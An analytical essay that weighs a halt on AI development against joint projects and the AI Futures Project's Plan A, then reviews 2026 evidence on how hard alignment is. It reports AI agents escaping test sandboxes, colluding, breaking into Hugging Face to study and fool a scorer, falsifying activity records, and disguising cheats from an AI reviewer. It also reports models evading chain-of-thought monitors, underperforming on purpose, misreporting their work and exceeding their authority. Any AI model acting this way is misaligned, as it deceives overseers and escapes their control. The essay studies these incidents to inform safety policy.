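MIRI's team wants to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, rather than wait and pause later, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once such a system exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive monitoring. The treaty therefore aims to stop progress before AGI that could automate AI research, well short of ASI. A joint project that keeps training more capable models could pass that point before its members noticed.

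The team's other answer is that automated alignment research is an irresponsible gamble. A joint project would have more time than a racing company to check whether the AIs doing its alignment research could be trusted, but the checking would be just as difficult.

MIRI's paper cites two proposals for a joint project, MAGIC and one by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage warns that it is hard to reason about all "CERN for AI" proposals at once. The designs differ in how far they replace existing companies, the order of their steps and how they sell what they develop, and these choices may lead to very different outcomes. If companies outside the project can carry on as before, the race continues, and the project lacks even the benefit that the second premise grants. Forethought's coalition of democracies has the same problem if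 China stays out.

### Replies for the joint project

A joint project could stop before building ASI. MAGIC, for example, would become a halt if it couldn't prove its systems safe. This answers the argument as stated, since the third step covers only a project that builds ASI anyway. But the project might not stop in practice. Its staff would have spent years working towards a more capable system, its members would be waiting for their share of the profits, and the evidence of danger might be ambiguous. At level 8 or above, there might be no evidence until it was too late. A halt puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume, so uncertainty alone is enough to keep it in place.

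A project can also do the missing alignment research. Nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb when physicists first proposed one, and the Manhattan Project was set up to find out. But researchers could also work on alignment during a halt, using existing models and training runs below the limits. The project's advantage is access to stronger models. This would help a lot in the middle of the difficulty scale, but near the top the project would gain little useful evidence from those models and take on most of the danger.

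The third reply is that a halt has to end somehow, unless people give up ASI permanently. Barnett and Scher hope that a more mature field will then build it "in a cautious, safe, and coordinated manner", possibly through a collaboration like CERN. MIRI therefore objects to a joint project now, but not necessarily to one that starts after the science has improved.

Some people who have debated MIRI's treaty online say it has no plan for ending the halt. Others answer that it creates an international body with the power to change the rules, and that rival plans offer little more. The second group is right that the treaty provides a way to decide to end the halt. It doesn't settle how governments would agree that the alignment problem had been solved, but MAGIC leaves that open too.

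The remaining disagreement is mainly about order. MIRI wants the alignment science developed before a joint project starts, while supporters of MAGIC want the project to develop it. Hard alignment favours MIRI's order if the halt lasts long enough for the research to succeed. That advantage could disappear if a halt is much more likely to collapse than a joint project.

### An illustrative calculation

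A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. The numbers in it are invented for illustration and don't come from any of the documents. The risk of catastrophe under either plan is

$$br + (1-b)x,$$

where $b$ is the chance that the plan breaks down and developers start racing again, $r$ is the risk of catastrophe after a breakdown, and $x$ is the risk if the plan holds. For a joint project, $x$ is $j$, the risk that it builds something it can't control. For a halt, $x$ is $e$, the risk that remains when governments end the halt in good order and resume development.

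If both plans are equally likely to break down, the risk after a breakdown is the same for both and cancels out. Leaving aside the downsides of delay, the halt is then safer whenever $e$ is less than $j$. This condition seems likely to hold at any level of difficulty where the extra research time is useful, so the case for a joint project must depend on a difference in $b$.

Suppose a joint project has a 30% chance of breaking down and a halt has a 60% chance. The project might last longer because its members benefit from it and can hope to benefit more.

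| | Risk after breakdown ($r$) | Risk if the project holds ($j$) | Risk if the halt holds ($e$) | Total risk, joint project | Total risk, halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate difficulty | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.26 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

A joint project is slightly safer than a halt if alignment is moderately difficult, because it is less likely to break down. If alignment is hard, a halt is much safer, since a joint project will probably cause a catastrophe even if it does not break down.

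Nobody knows which row describes the real world. If $p$ is the probability that alignment is hard, the halt has the lower expected risk when

$$0.25p > 0.035(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 12%. The threshold is low because the halt gains far more in the hard case than it loses in the moderate one. This is the argument that Martin and colleagues' reader made against their grid, with numbers attached.

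The threshold depends heavily on how likely the halt is to break down. If that chance is 80%, the halt's total risk rises to 0.33 in the moderate case and 0.74 in the hard one, and $p$ has to be above about 54% before the halt is better. If the other numbers stay the same, the choice depends on how hard alignment is only when the halt's chance of breaking down is between 50% and about 91%. Below that range the halt is better in both rows, and above it the halt is worse in both.

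The high value of $j$ in the hard row also assumes that the project rarely stops. Suppose a project that continued had a 90% risk of catastrophe, while one that stopped in time had only the 10% risk of a halt that ends in good order. A value of 0.8 for $j$ then means that the project stops in time in one case out of eight. If it stopped in time in at least 57% of cases, it would be at least as safe as the halt, even with hard alignment.

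That result understates the project's risk, because it assumes that members would stay as loyal to a project that had stopped as to one that was making progress. They may have joined for benefits that a stopped project could no longer offer. If a stopped project broke down as often as a halt, its total risk would be 0.58, the same as the halt's, and any chance that it failed to stop would make its risk higher. Under hard alignment, a joint project with a good stopping rule can therefore be safer than a halt only if something else about it keeps the members together after it stops.

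### What the model leaves out

The model does not count the losses from delay. A halt postpones medical advances and economic growth, and people still face pandemics and nuclear war in the meantime. Someone who considered those losses large might prefer the joint project even if its risk of catastrophe were a few percentage points higher than the halt's. The losses would have to be much larger to outweigh the gap of 0.25 in the hard row.

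The model also treats every breakdown as equally dangerous. If a halt collapsed after fifteen years, the world might have many more chips and no experience with more capable systems, so progress could be sudden. If a joint project collapsed, its members might leave with everything they needed to build ASI on their own. Either collapse could push $r$ above the figures in the table. A late collapse might also leave behind years of useful alignment research.

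Lock-in is another omission. A successful joint project would control the most powerful technology in the world, and a dispute among its members over who controlled the AI could be dangerous even if the AI followed instructions perfectly.

The chance that a halt breaks down may also depend on how hard alignment is. Forethought wants detailed designs for an international project, and MIRI wants its treaty, ready in case an event suddenly changes political sentiment. An event frightening enough to make either plan possible might well be an AI system escaping control. That would be evidence that alignment is hard, which favours the halt, and would also give governments a reason to keep the halt in place.

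Finally, the model starts after governments have adopted one of the plans. It doesn't include the chance that they adopt neither.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026, describes a course between a halt and a joint project. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new one presents Plan A, which is what the group thinks governments should do to avoid both outcomes. The group compares Plan A with four alternatives, including a halt (Plan S). In a launch post also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" and emphasise that it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

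A summary in the Japanese trade press, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, sets out the main stages:

- In 2029 the US and China agree to stop developing new models for a time, while people continue to use existing ones.
- By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages further development.
- From 2030 to 2035 AI advances in steps, but no further than the level of the best human experts.
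- From 2035 to 2039 it stays at that level while researchers learn to train honest, well-meaning systems and verify that they are safe.
- From 2040 governments relax the limits, and AI systems that check their successors help developers move on to ASI.

Without the deal, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

Plan A is not a joint project in the sense used here, because dozens of companies in several countries keep building AI. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing. Companies share their work mostly by publishing it. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tells Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. He wants outsiders to be able to check a company's safety work, and he expects the research to go better when everyone can see it.

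In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives four principles for the deal. The first three are to buy time by preventing an explosive period of AI-driven AI research, to be totally transparent about research, and to spread AI widely. He considers control by a monopoly or a small group of companies terrible, even if their AI is obedient, because one president or a few chief executives would command an enormous workforce of superhuman AIs. This is an objection to MAGIC that doesn't depend on alignment being hard.

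The last principle is that states should be able to reverse the progress made under the deal. If the deal collapsed after several years, developers might resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, and AI would advance faster than if there had been no deal. Kokotajlo therefore wants states to destroy the data centres built after the deal began if it breaks down. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to lower $r$ in the model above. It would also make breaking the deal less tempting, as long as states believed the data centres would be destroyed.

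### What Plan A assumes about alignment

Kokotajlo thinks the alignment problem is probably solvable but will take much longer than a few months. Because a capable AI could hide its bad intentions, developers can't count on noticing and fixing each failure. He also expects the way AI works to change several times before superintelligence. Developers might have to stop after each change, and perhaps repeat some training with a different design.

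He doubts that human researchers could solve the problem alone in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI systems could solve the rest in a few years if they were actually aligned, about as capable as human experts, and able to think a hundred times faster. Aschenbrenner also bets on automated research, but Plan A allows years for it rather than however many months the US is ahead.

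The plan therefore works only if human-level AI is no harder to align than about level 7, the last level at which experiments still help. Superintelligence could be harder to align than that, since the AI researchers would work on that problem. If human-level systems deceived everyone, Plan A would have billions of unreliable AI researchers across dozens of companies. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but people would have to recognise that it was unsolved in order to extend the pause.

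Overall, Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve these problems in time. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do.

### Why Plan A's authors don't prefer a halt

One of Plan A's six authors has compared it with a halt of at least three to five years followed by very slow development, and considers the halt much better than any of the racing strategies but worse than Plan A, mainly because an international deal might not last. The author puts the risk of a deal failing within five years at roughly 35–40%, split about equally between the deal dissolving and it no longer working properly, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

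A deal might end after three years. By then, people under Plan A would have used better AI for alignment research and government decisions, while a halt would have given them time but much less useful work. The author also guesses that a halt would be more likely to fail, because the better AI under Plan A could provide tools for keeping the deal together. If the risk of failure were very low, the author would consider the two plans close in value, with the halt possibly ahead.

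This matches the model above, where the case against a halt also rests on breakdown. The estimate can be extended to longer periods if the risk stays the same every year, which is a crude assumption. A 37.5% chance of failure in five years then becomes

$$1 - 0.625^2 \approx 61\%$$

over ten years and about 85% over twenty. The values of 60% and 80% in the example are therefore in the range that this author's view implies for a halt lasting one or two decades.

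But Plan A is also a ten-year deal, so the same calculation gives it about a 61% chance of failing before it reaches superintelligence. The plan relies on better AI making the later years safer than the early ones. The paper concedes that AI progress might instead destabilise the deal.

Kokotajlo's 15% is also hard to reconcile with a high chance of failure. Even if Plan A were perfectly safe while it lasted, a 37.5% chance of failure would be consistent with an overall risk of 15% only if a failed deal led to catastrophe no more than 40% of the time. Yet he thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. Perhaps he expects even a few years of the deal to make the later race much safer, or his 15% may assume the deal holds. He and his co-author may also disagree.

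### Criticism from people who want more speed

Semafor's *View*, a column on the plan, reports that accelerationists, who favour the fastest possible AI progress, reject the belief that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. A reader of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten complains that a slowdown would delay useful inventions and weaken the best available remedy for falling fertility and productivity. Another reader replies that ordinary market forces could concentrate power or gradually push people aside even if AI never tried to take over.

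The complaint about lost benefits is weaker against Plan A than against a halt. In Plan A's scenario, GDP grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo says that even AI frozen at its 2026 abilities would change the world about as much as the internet did over twenty years. If he is right, a halt would also allow considerable growth, though less than Plan A.

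Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument behind those forecasts poor even for someone who accepts the technological one. He thinks one plainly absurd premise is reason enough to distrust the rest of the scenario, including its policy advice. The second inference goes too far, because the case for slowing down rests on the risk of losing control, not on any particular growth rate. But the forecasts do affect whether the deal would last. If growth were ordinary, members would have less to lose by leaving, and one of Plan A's main advantages over a halt would shrink.

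Semafor's columnist likes the plan's optimism about growth but says it "reads a bit like a fairy tale", because world leaders would have to put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to publish the plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to happen.

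### Criticism from people who want a halt

Supporters of a halt have argued that Plan A is harder to carry out than their own proposal, which simply bars everyone from training new AI until there is very strong agreement that it's a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to judge repeatedly which steps are safe while companies keep developing AI, and nobody has worked out how to write regulations that separate good safety cases from bad ones. One supporter of a halt thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments turn out to be unexpectedly competent. The author who prefers Plan A agrees that a halt would be simpler and harder to get wrong, at least in its first phase.

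Another critic worries about the number of developers. Every company would have to apply the best available safety methods correctly, year after year, to systems as capable as the best human experts. Suppose that there were thirty companies, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a disastrous mistake. Over five years, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 78\%.$$

These numbers are also invented. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, and total transparency should help companies catch each other's errors. Still, the calculation shows a disadvantage of spreading AI widely that a single joint project would mostly avoid.

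The same critic doubts that better AI would speed up alignment research enough to justify the danger, because AI systems tend to be good at work that isn't the bottleneck. This may be the most important disagreement between the two camps. If AI systems can do the hardest parts of alignment research, a year of Plan A achieves far more than a year of a halt. Otherwise, Plan A brings the world close to superintelligence for little benefit. Plan A would also have passed the point where MIRI wants to stop, since AI that matches top experts could presumably automate AI research.

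Open publication is another likely point of conflict, because MIRI's treaty restricts research into better algorithms while Plan A would publish it. Under Plan A, a secret project could use everyone else's discoveries, but Kokotajlo expects it to fall behind because it would have only smuggled chips while the open projects had nearly all the world's compute. Under a halt, a secret project with perhaps 100,000 chips might overtake everyone, because nobody else would be making progress. Plan A is therefore less vulnerable to cheating while it lasts, but if it collapsed, more developers would have the knowledge to race.

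Mowshowitz briefly answers many of these criticisms in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He agrees that going slower would be better if it were possible, but thinks the question is what is achievable, and tells people who find the plan unrealistic to start working on an alternative. Some critics find the plan too slow and others too fast, which he takes as a sign that the scenario is doing something right. It is a weak sign, because a bad compromise can draw the same objections.

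Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that no other proposal has a scenario as detailed as Plan A's, and he would like to see several competing ones. Because neither a halt nor a joint project has a year-by-year account, critics can list the awkward moments in Plan A but cannot see those in its rivals.

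## Evidence on how hard alignment is

A halt's advantage over a joint project depends largely on how likely it is that alignment is hard, and most of the plans assume an answer without arguing for it at length. Several results from 2026 bear on the question, most of them from AI companies studying their own models. These companies have better data than outsiders, but also a reason to present it favourably.

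An observation helps place alignment on the ten-level scale only if it would be more likely at some levels than at others. For example, an AI trying to fool its grader would be surprising if alignment were as easy as level 1, so seeing this is evidence that alignment is harder. A polite answer from a chatbot doesn't help, because people would expect one at every level.

### Automated researchers and known failures

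Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a small part of that idea at Anthropic. They had agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

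For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model, and a separate program scored the model on three to five tests. The agents knew which tests these were but never saw the questions. If the model failed to improve on even one test, it scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

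The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The gains carried over to a test hidden from the agents and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For almost every failure, the gains also appeared in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the people, according to Anthropic's summary.

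Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. An agent also cost about \$4 an hour, compared with \$150 for a person. The result is better evidence that trying many ideas cheaply works than that AI systems have better ideas.

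In another experiment, closer to what a developer would need, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People would face a similar problem when supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

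These results are modest evidence against levels 8–10, because methods that worked on small models kept working on larger ones. But a fivefold increase in size is tiny compared with the gap between a small open model and ASI. The results can't distinguish levels 1–3 from levels 4–7, because all ten failures show up in tests, unlike the deception expected from level 4 upwards.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are too vague for people to check reliably. Even an AI doing this research honestly could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. Plans that hand alignment research over to AI depend on this hard-to-check research, which Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided.

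Even on the measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

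### What a low risk rating means

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes how the company tested the model and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model achieved the best scores so far on an audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its instructions or do something hard to reverse. Anthropic had extended its tests to cover impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but says they still have limits.

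The audit is evidence that models don't inevitably behave worse as they become more capable. Its results fit levels 1–3 well but don't rule out a higher level, because a model that recognised the scenarios as tests might behave better in them than elsewhere.

The risk rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems, because it also depends on the models' capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that their known flaws would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. A model with bad goals could therefore still get a low rating if it was too weak to hide them or if monitoring would catch it. As models improve, Anthropic will no longer be able to argue that they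 are too weak to act covertly, however hard alignment is.

Anthropic also says the assessment could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than it thinks, or if their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Such a sudden change is the main danger at level 8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, had described the alignment risk from an earlier model, Fable 5, as "very low". The change to "low" by September is small, but it doesn't suggest growing confidence.

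METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, checked the argument in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms can find gaps in the reasoning but can't independently test how the models behave.

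*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but the search looked for signs of internet access and would have missed other kinds of misbehaviour. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

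### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack that alarmed Amodei began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped from their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a separate account by three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

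About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to get information for the group. In a separate study, Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

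Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. But within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Trying to fool the scorer is more worrying than stealing answers, because it involves studying an overseer in order to deceive it.

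However, the overseer in this case was a program. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". But the agents did learn to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The ones investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests.

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one case, an agent supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. The model mainly responsible for the attack increasingly tried to get around restrictions during part of its training. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In later tests, models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with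 the instructions and software from OpenAI's products.

The incident makes levels 1 and 2 less likely, since ordinary training had rewarded the wrong behaviour and nobody had corrected it in time. Level 3 is harder to rule out, because its methods are supposed to work only if developers apply them carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and in June staff connected suspicious activity to a security test but decided not to stop it. The incident may therefore be better evidence of how carefully OpenAI was working than of what the best available methods can do.

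It can't separate levels 4–7 from levels 8–10. Researchers could read the agents' reasoning and look for causes in their training, but the lessons might not apply to later systems.

The independent investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. According to Platformer, they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had lied to them in its analysis.

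### Two readings of the same incident

Early reactions to the incident differed widely. A Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's report thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Stratechery's *Hugging Face* coverage called the takeaways "more encouraging than people realize". Platformer reports that Cotra, who had investigated the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

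The optimists think the agents were trying too hard to pass a test, not seeking power, and expect better tasks and clearer instructions to fix most of the problem. The pessimists focus on the agents' methods. Hundreds of agents stole credentials, recruited each other and falsified records in pursuit of a harmless goal, and more capable agents could do the same things better.

They also disagree about which conditions matter. The hundredfold improvement is reassuring for people who use OpenAI's products, but less so about research inside AI companies, where the most capable models appear first and, as OpenAI acknowledges, often run without the safeguards in its products.

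People who agree about all this can still reach different conclusions if they started from different beliefs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such an incident by 2026 was 20% if alignment is at levels 1–3 and 60% in either of the other bands. The table shows how two readers should revise their beliefs.

| | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–7 | Levels 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided reader, before | 33% | 33% | 33% |
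| Undecided reader, after | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Optimist, before | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Optimist, after | 57% | 32% | 11% |

Both readers have used the evidence correctly, but the optimist still thinks alignment is probably easy. Neither has learned anything about whether the middle or the top band is more likely.

Pessimists and optimists about alignment can also make their views impossible to test. A pessimist who counts bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard has to count good behaviour as at least weak evidence that it isn't, rather than dismiss it all as deception. An optimist who calls every incident a bug should be able to say how many such bugs would change their mind.

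### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The monitoring problem lies in the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Astra has more control over this text than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. According to the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, merely mentioning a monitor can make the model shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Only six months earlier, OpenAI had tested 13 models and found that they couldn't reliably control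 their written reasoning even when told to (Bishop, 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*).

Weaker monitoring makes good results harder to trust. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices it. If the monitor's success rate fell from 80% to 40%, the flags would halve even if the model behaved equally badly. Nothing suggests that detection fell that far in ordinary work, and OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor. OpenAI has found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text.

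Lower monitorability makes the bands harder to tell apart, but it doesn't make any of them much less likely, because a well-aligned model can also write less about its reasoning. It would also make alignment at levels 4–7 more dangerous to attempt, since developers at those levels need to notice deception before they can correct it. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, quoted by The Stack, says chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's looped design, which lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, might encourage other companies to go further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning at all.

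The UK's AI Security Institute got less favourable results for Astra than OpenAI did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of simulated security exercises, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a more capable model could attempt fewer attacks but complete more.

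Later that month, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also exceeded its authority without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to train models to persist without weakening their respect for limits.

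This counts against levels 1 and 2, because a known problem got worse in a more capable model while OpenAI was trying to fix it. But OpenAI found the problem before release, so the deception wasn't very well hidden. If a routine change to training solves the problem, level 3 will look more plausible. If the deception returns in a form that is harder to detect, level 4 or above will look more plausible.

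OpenAI's monitoring has also worked faster since July. When another OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, a monitor flagged it after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In July, OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended.

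### From present systems to ASI

Every result so far comes from systems whose work people can still check, at least with effort, which may not be true of ASI.

Alignment failures are also still survivable. OpenAI contained its agents, studied what happened and changed its procedures. A method that fails once in a thousand uses may be good enough for a coding assistant, but not for an ASI that could stop anyone from correcting it.

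Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that had rewarded bad behaviour at OpenAI. They point out that serious failures in future systems may appear only after the systems have worked for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could fall behind capabilities, which are easier to measure.

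Bad results may not carry over to later models either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks and a faulty test environment, and developers can correct both. More capable models may also be better at inferring what people want, which would help if their training led them to act on it.

### What would separate the bands

The observations in the table are inferences from the definitions of the levels, and none would be conclusive on its own.

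| Observation | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several generations of more capable models cause no serious new failures, and routine fixes last | Levels 1–3 | Existing methods are enough when developers apply them carefully |
| Models behave equally well when they have strong reasons to think nobody is watching | Levels 1–3 | Their good behaviour doesn't depend on supervision |
| Models pass ordinary tests, but examining their internals reveals deception, and correcting it also works on the next generation | Levels 4–7 | Experimental methods find problems that behaviour conceals |
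| AI researchers do reliable work on questions whose answers people can confirm only later | Levels 4–7, if ordinary training fails on the same questions | Better oversight works beyond what people can check directly |
| Methods that worked on one generation suddenly fail on the next, without warning signs | Levels 8–10 | Experiments on weaker systems are a poor guide to stronger ones |
| Researchers find a sound general argument that nobody can control a superintelligence | Level 10 | More time and better engineering wouldn't help |

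Evidence for the top band is the hardest to get safely, because a sudden failure in a very capable system might itself be the catastrophe. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on past generations of AI to predict which new failures will appear in the next one, which could provide an earlier test. If the forecasts were usually right, level 8 would become less likely. If they repeatedly missed serious failures in models only slightly more capable, developers would have a reason to stop well before ASI.

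## Whether a halt can be agreed and enforced

Better evidence about alignment wouldn't settle the ranking if people who agree about alignment still disagree about a halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* and MIRI's papers both expect automated AI research at full speed to end in loss of control, yet *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a halt unviable and MIRI considers it necessary.

Part of the disagreement is over what "halt" means, since Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt and MIRI proposes an enforced one. The rest is about governments. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments see AI as a route to military dominance, and that voluntary pauses by companies "cannot change this reality". MIRI's team admits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet, but thinks this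 can change and wants the treaty ready when it does. Martin and colleagues leave feasibility out of their grid, so it favours a moratorium at level 8 even though they think governments are less likely to adopt a moratorium than any other strategy.

Someone could accept everything these documents say about loss of control and still prefer either deterrence or a halt. The choice depends on whether states would agree to stop, whether they could check that others had stopped, and how long limits on compute would keep working as algorithms improve.

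### Would states agree?

MIRI's case for agreement starts with the US and China. If both wanted a halt, MIRI expects they would bring in nearly every other country, first by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then by imposing sanctions if necessary. Both countries have good reason to fear a superintelligence that nobody controls, whoever builds it.

A halt is harder to agree because a government can fear superintelligence and still want the AI that comes just before it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI-enabled superweapon. One would overturn nuclear deterrence and leave a single state dominant. The other would leave deterrence intact but still let a state subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure. Military leaders might hope to get such a cyberweapon without approaching superintelligence,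 but the limits in MIRI's treaty apply long before that point. This is a stronger objection to a halt than the claim that leaders don't care about extinction, because it applies even to leaders who do.

Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, was about as pessimistic as MIRI about whether people could control a superintelligence, yet he was helping to run one of the companies in the AI race. In November 2026, when he was Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay about the risk of losing control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy.

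### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and contain nothing about limits. The dialogue's name in the American text is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name doesn't mean the two governments are discussing ASI.

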